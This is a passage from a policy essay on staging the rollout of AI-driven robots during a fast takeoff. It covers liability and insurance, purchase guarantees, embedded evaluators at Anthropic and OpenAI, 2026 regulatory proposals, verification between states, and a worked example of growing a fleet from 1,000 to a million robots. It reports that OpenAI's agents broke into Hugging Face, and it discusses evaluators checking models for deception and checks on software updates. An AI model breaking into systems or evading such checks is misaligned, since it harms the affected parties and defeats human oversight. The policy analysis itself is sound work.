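Vermeer and colleagues think nearly all restrictions on robots' capabilities, and perhaps all, would hurt a country's competitiveness. They also expect some makers to obey the letter of a ban while evading its purpose. A cap on fleet size is harder to evade than a ban on a capability because officials can count robots more easily than they can define a capability.

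### Liability and insurance

Courts act after the harm, but a maker that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon strengthen that reason. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. The maker also remains responsible for faults that its updates introduce.

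The directive also allows up to 25 years for claims over injuries that were slow to appear. In most countries a maker can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available at the time. A maker that skipped a pilot would struggle to argue this about a fault the pilot would have exposed.

Liability deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose the owner of an AI-run chemical plant is worth $1 billion, and the plant has a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. A trial that costs $50 million would remove the risk. The trial is worth 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, to society. But the owner can lose at most $1 billion, so the trial is worth only 1% of that, or $10 million, to the owner, who skips it.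 A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race has even less to lose from liability.

Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident will want to see the trial results before offering cover. California requires self-driving car companies to prove that they can pay $5 million in damages, which would cover most single crashes but very little of the damage from a fault that hit a whole fleet. American nuclear operators carry $500 million of cover per site and share an additional pool of roughly $16 billion. Every operator pays into the pool after a large accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

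Robots would be hard to insure. Insurers have no record of past losses for a new AI system, and one bad update could bring claims from every household at once. If insurers refused to cover a large fleet, their refusal would hold back the rollout. A government in a hurry could remove that obstacle by insuring the maker.

Lawsuits are also too slow to rely on in a fast takeoff. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California sued the company over that and other incidents in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Four months is quick for a lawsuit, but a final judgment could take years, and the takeoff might be over by then.

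Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI already face massive product liability if their systems enable a damaging cyberattack. Amodei wants to keep that liability but says it is not enough on its own, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The judgment-proof problem supports Amodei where the harm could be vast, because a company may be unable to pay the full damages. Sacks has a better case when a robot breaks its owner's wrist, since almost any maker could afford to pay.

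### Paying developers to wait

A buyer can also make it profitable for companies to take their time. Operation Warp Speed's contracts did this for vaccines by guaranteeing a market to companies that did not come first. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched another model, a $1.5 billion advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. It subsidised only vaccines that met a preset standard, and several makers could earn a share, whereas a prize for only the first would have encouraged them to rush.

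For robots, the contract should specify a test they must pass rather than a particular model, because in a fast takeoff any particular model would be out of date by delivery. The guarantee has to be worth at least the profit the maker expects to lose by waiting. That is affordable for hospital robots or power grid equipment, where the state is already a large customer, but much less so for a consumer product with a worldwide market.

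Indemnity, a promise to cover a company's legal losses, can discourage or encourage testing, depending on when the company gets it. During the pandemic, American law protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits over COVID-19 vaccines unless they had committed wilful misconduct. A robot maker that got such protection at the start would lose one of its reasons to test, but if it had to pass an independent trial first, it would have a new reason to finish the trial.

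Governments can make such promises within weeks if they already have the money. In an emergency they become more generous, but they are also tempted to drop the conditions attached to the promises.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A regulator or buyer who sets a test has to know whether the product really passed it. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

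In October, Anthropic became the first company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received this access along with company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company, but Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it.

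An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows how much such access can reveal. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and found that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

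METR published this awkward conclusion shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, so the company did not suppress it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair concern, but the cuts mean that outsiders must largely take METR's word.

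OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work assessing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Apollo has four months. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and selects the staff it may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements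 over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

Evaluators also struggle to keep up. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Faster AI research would produce still more material to check.

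None of these evaluators can stop a release, but they can shorten the time a developer can hide its progress. Hidden progress is one of the things that make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. At a robot maker, two or three evaluators with access to the accident logs could confirm that a trial was still running after the next one had begun. But a company that admits evaluators by contract can give the next ones less access, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is close.

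### The proposals of 2026

A law could give evaluators the right to enter companies and attach consequences to what they find. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines such a law for frontier AI and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally. The government could block models it judged unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. According to *Anthropic* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, regulators could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a reactor.

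The waiting period would indirectly help pilot trials of robots. If a much stronger model arrives every month, a robot is three generations behind by the end of a 100-day trial. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, the robot is more likely to be only one generation behind, so its maker loses less by finishing the trial.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June, also proposed independent evaluation, but it might hardly apply to robots. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. It addresses four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. A small robot maker that licensed its AI from a laboratory would fall below the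 revenue and spending thresholds, and a robot scalding a child would not fall under any of the four dangers. The framework would leave consumer protection to the states, so a state could still require staged permits for robots.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, for gates based on capability. The Next Web reported (November 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity would also be of little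 use in deciding whether a robot is ready for the next stage, since predicting text well is no evidence that it will behave safely on a staircase.

Critics suspect the laboratories' motives. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that demanding their preferred rules first would look like a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. He also denied that METR was independent, citing ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes the same charge about the wider network of safety organisations. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though laboratories give it free use of their models. It has also published conclusions that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic.

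Companies should not choose their own examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps faster and more independently. Staged permits could also favor large companies, which can more easily afford to prepare a long safety case. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring little evidence for a fleet of ten robots and a great deal for a million.

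Any American law also has to pass in time. Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far more slowly than AI. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, bills have largely stalled, but that could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and "kill switches", might attract that many. If a takeoff began next year, a broader law could easily come too late.

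### What states would have to check

A national permit can't restrict what a rival does in its own country. Two governments that wanted to keep their rollouts staged would each have to verify how many robots the other was building, where those robots worked and what software they ran.

Production is the easiest to check, because factories are large and inspectors could compare a factory's declared output with its purchases of scarce parts, such as the planetary reducers that humanoids need. This method would fail for small drones, which people can assemble in workshops. Sites are harder to check, because no army will readily let foreign inspectors into its depots.

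Software is the hardest thing to check, because a robot can pass an inspection and run a different AI the next day. Vermeer and colleagues doubt that inspections could keep up with very large numbers of robots. Random sampling would help. If 1% of a fleet runs unapproved software, checking 300 randomly chosen robots gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the fleet has 100,000 robots or ten million. But the inspectors would have to choose the robots themselves, and checking robots can't reveal an update that engineers have written but not yet sent.

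Proposals to verify computing power avoid part of this problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and proposes that states track their shipments, keep inventories, and build location checks into the chips. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is hard to do entirely in secret. Installing a finished model on robots takes far fewer, so an agreement about chips could slow the arrival of stronger AI without controlling how fast anyone deployed it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States speed up work on verification technology for parties that do not trust each other. For now, the United States and China have taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

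Hendrycks and colleagues propose a backstop based on threats of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project with cyberattacks on the training run or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would deter the bid. The threat could be carried out quickly and needs no treaty.

Threatening to disable a rival's AI is a poor way to enforce staged rollout. A state might risk a conflict to stop an AI that threatened its survival, but it is unlikely to risk one to make a competitor test its household robots for another two months. Disabling a million robots in people's homes could also hurt their owners. The threat is more believable against a robot army, but a state that mistook its rival's trial for a mass deployment could start the war it feared.

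### From 1,000 robots to a million

Suppose an American company has just put 1,000 household robots into homes and wants a million there in six months. A foreign rival has the same plan. The company is worth $2 billion, and a serious accident costs it $5 million in damages. It already has the factories and parts, so production doesn't hold it back.

The company could grow tenfold at a time, with 60 days at 1,000 robots, 60 at 10,000 and 60 at 100,000. If nothing went wrong, it could start on the full million on day 180. By the 3/n rule, the worst case in each of the two larger trials would be about 30 serious accidents. Three stages therefore fit the six-month target if faults are independent and show at once, and if each gate takes no time. If officials took three weeks over each of the three gates, as the FDA did with Pfizer's vaccine, the company would be ready for the full million on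 day 243, so keeping the stages would delay it by about two months.

A company would be tempted to jump straight from 1,000 robots to a million. After 60,000 robot-days without a serious accident, the accident rate could still be 1 in 20,000 robot-days. A million robots would then have 50 serious accidents a day, or 3,000 in 60 days. The damages would be $15 billion, but the owners cannot lose more than $2 billion. If the company jumps only after the 10,000-robot trial, the worst case falls to 300 accidents and $1.5 billion, which it could pay. Liability therefore deters the company least at the first gate, when it has the least evidence about how safe the robots are.

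| | Leaving 1,000 robots | Leaving 10,000 | Leaving 100,000 | New AI for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit with a fleet cap | Binds | Binds | Binds, unless the government grants an exemption | Binds if a new AI model needs a new permit |
| Liability alone | Too weak to stop a jump to a million | Covers the worst case | Covers the worst case | Too weak if the AI is largely untested |
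| Insurance for the full worst case | Insurers probably refuse the jump | Costly but possible | Binds lightly | Depends on the policy covering updates |
| Evaluators with the accident logs | Can expose a false record | Same | Same | Too late if the update goes out overnight |

In the United States today, such a company would face only liability and the general power of safety regulators to seek a recall after harm has appeared. A new rule would therefore add the most in the first column.

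The foreign rival would also need a permit to sell robots in America, so neither company would gain there by rushing. The American company would lose sales only in countries without such a rule. If the two-month delay lost it 50,000 sales there, at a profit of $4,000 each, it would lose $200 million in profit. A government could make that up with a purchase guarantee, payable after the last trial, for much less than the $15 billion that a jump could cost.

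The permit is most likely to fail at the third gate. By then the company's robots have a good record, 100,000 households like them, and the rival may already have a million robots of its own. Officials who suspected a harm that takes six months to show would be asking for more time just when the company had the most supporters. A credible report that the rival was also holding back would help them most at this gate, so that is when inspections abroad would be worth the effort. If a pandemic struck then, the government could raise the cap only for hospitals.

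Once the million robots are in homes, the company can replace their AI in one night. A cap on fleet size wouldn't prevent this, and lawsuits would come too late. If each update needed the regulator's signature, officials could limit it to 1% of the robots first, but the company would have to build the signature check into the robots before selling them. Robots sold without the check would accept any update the company sent, including one meant to remove a check added later.
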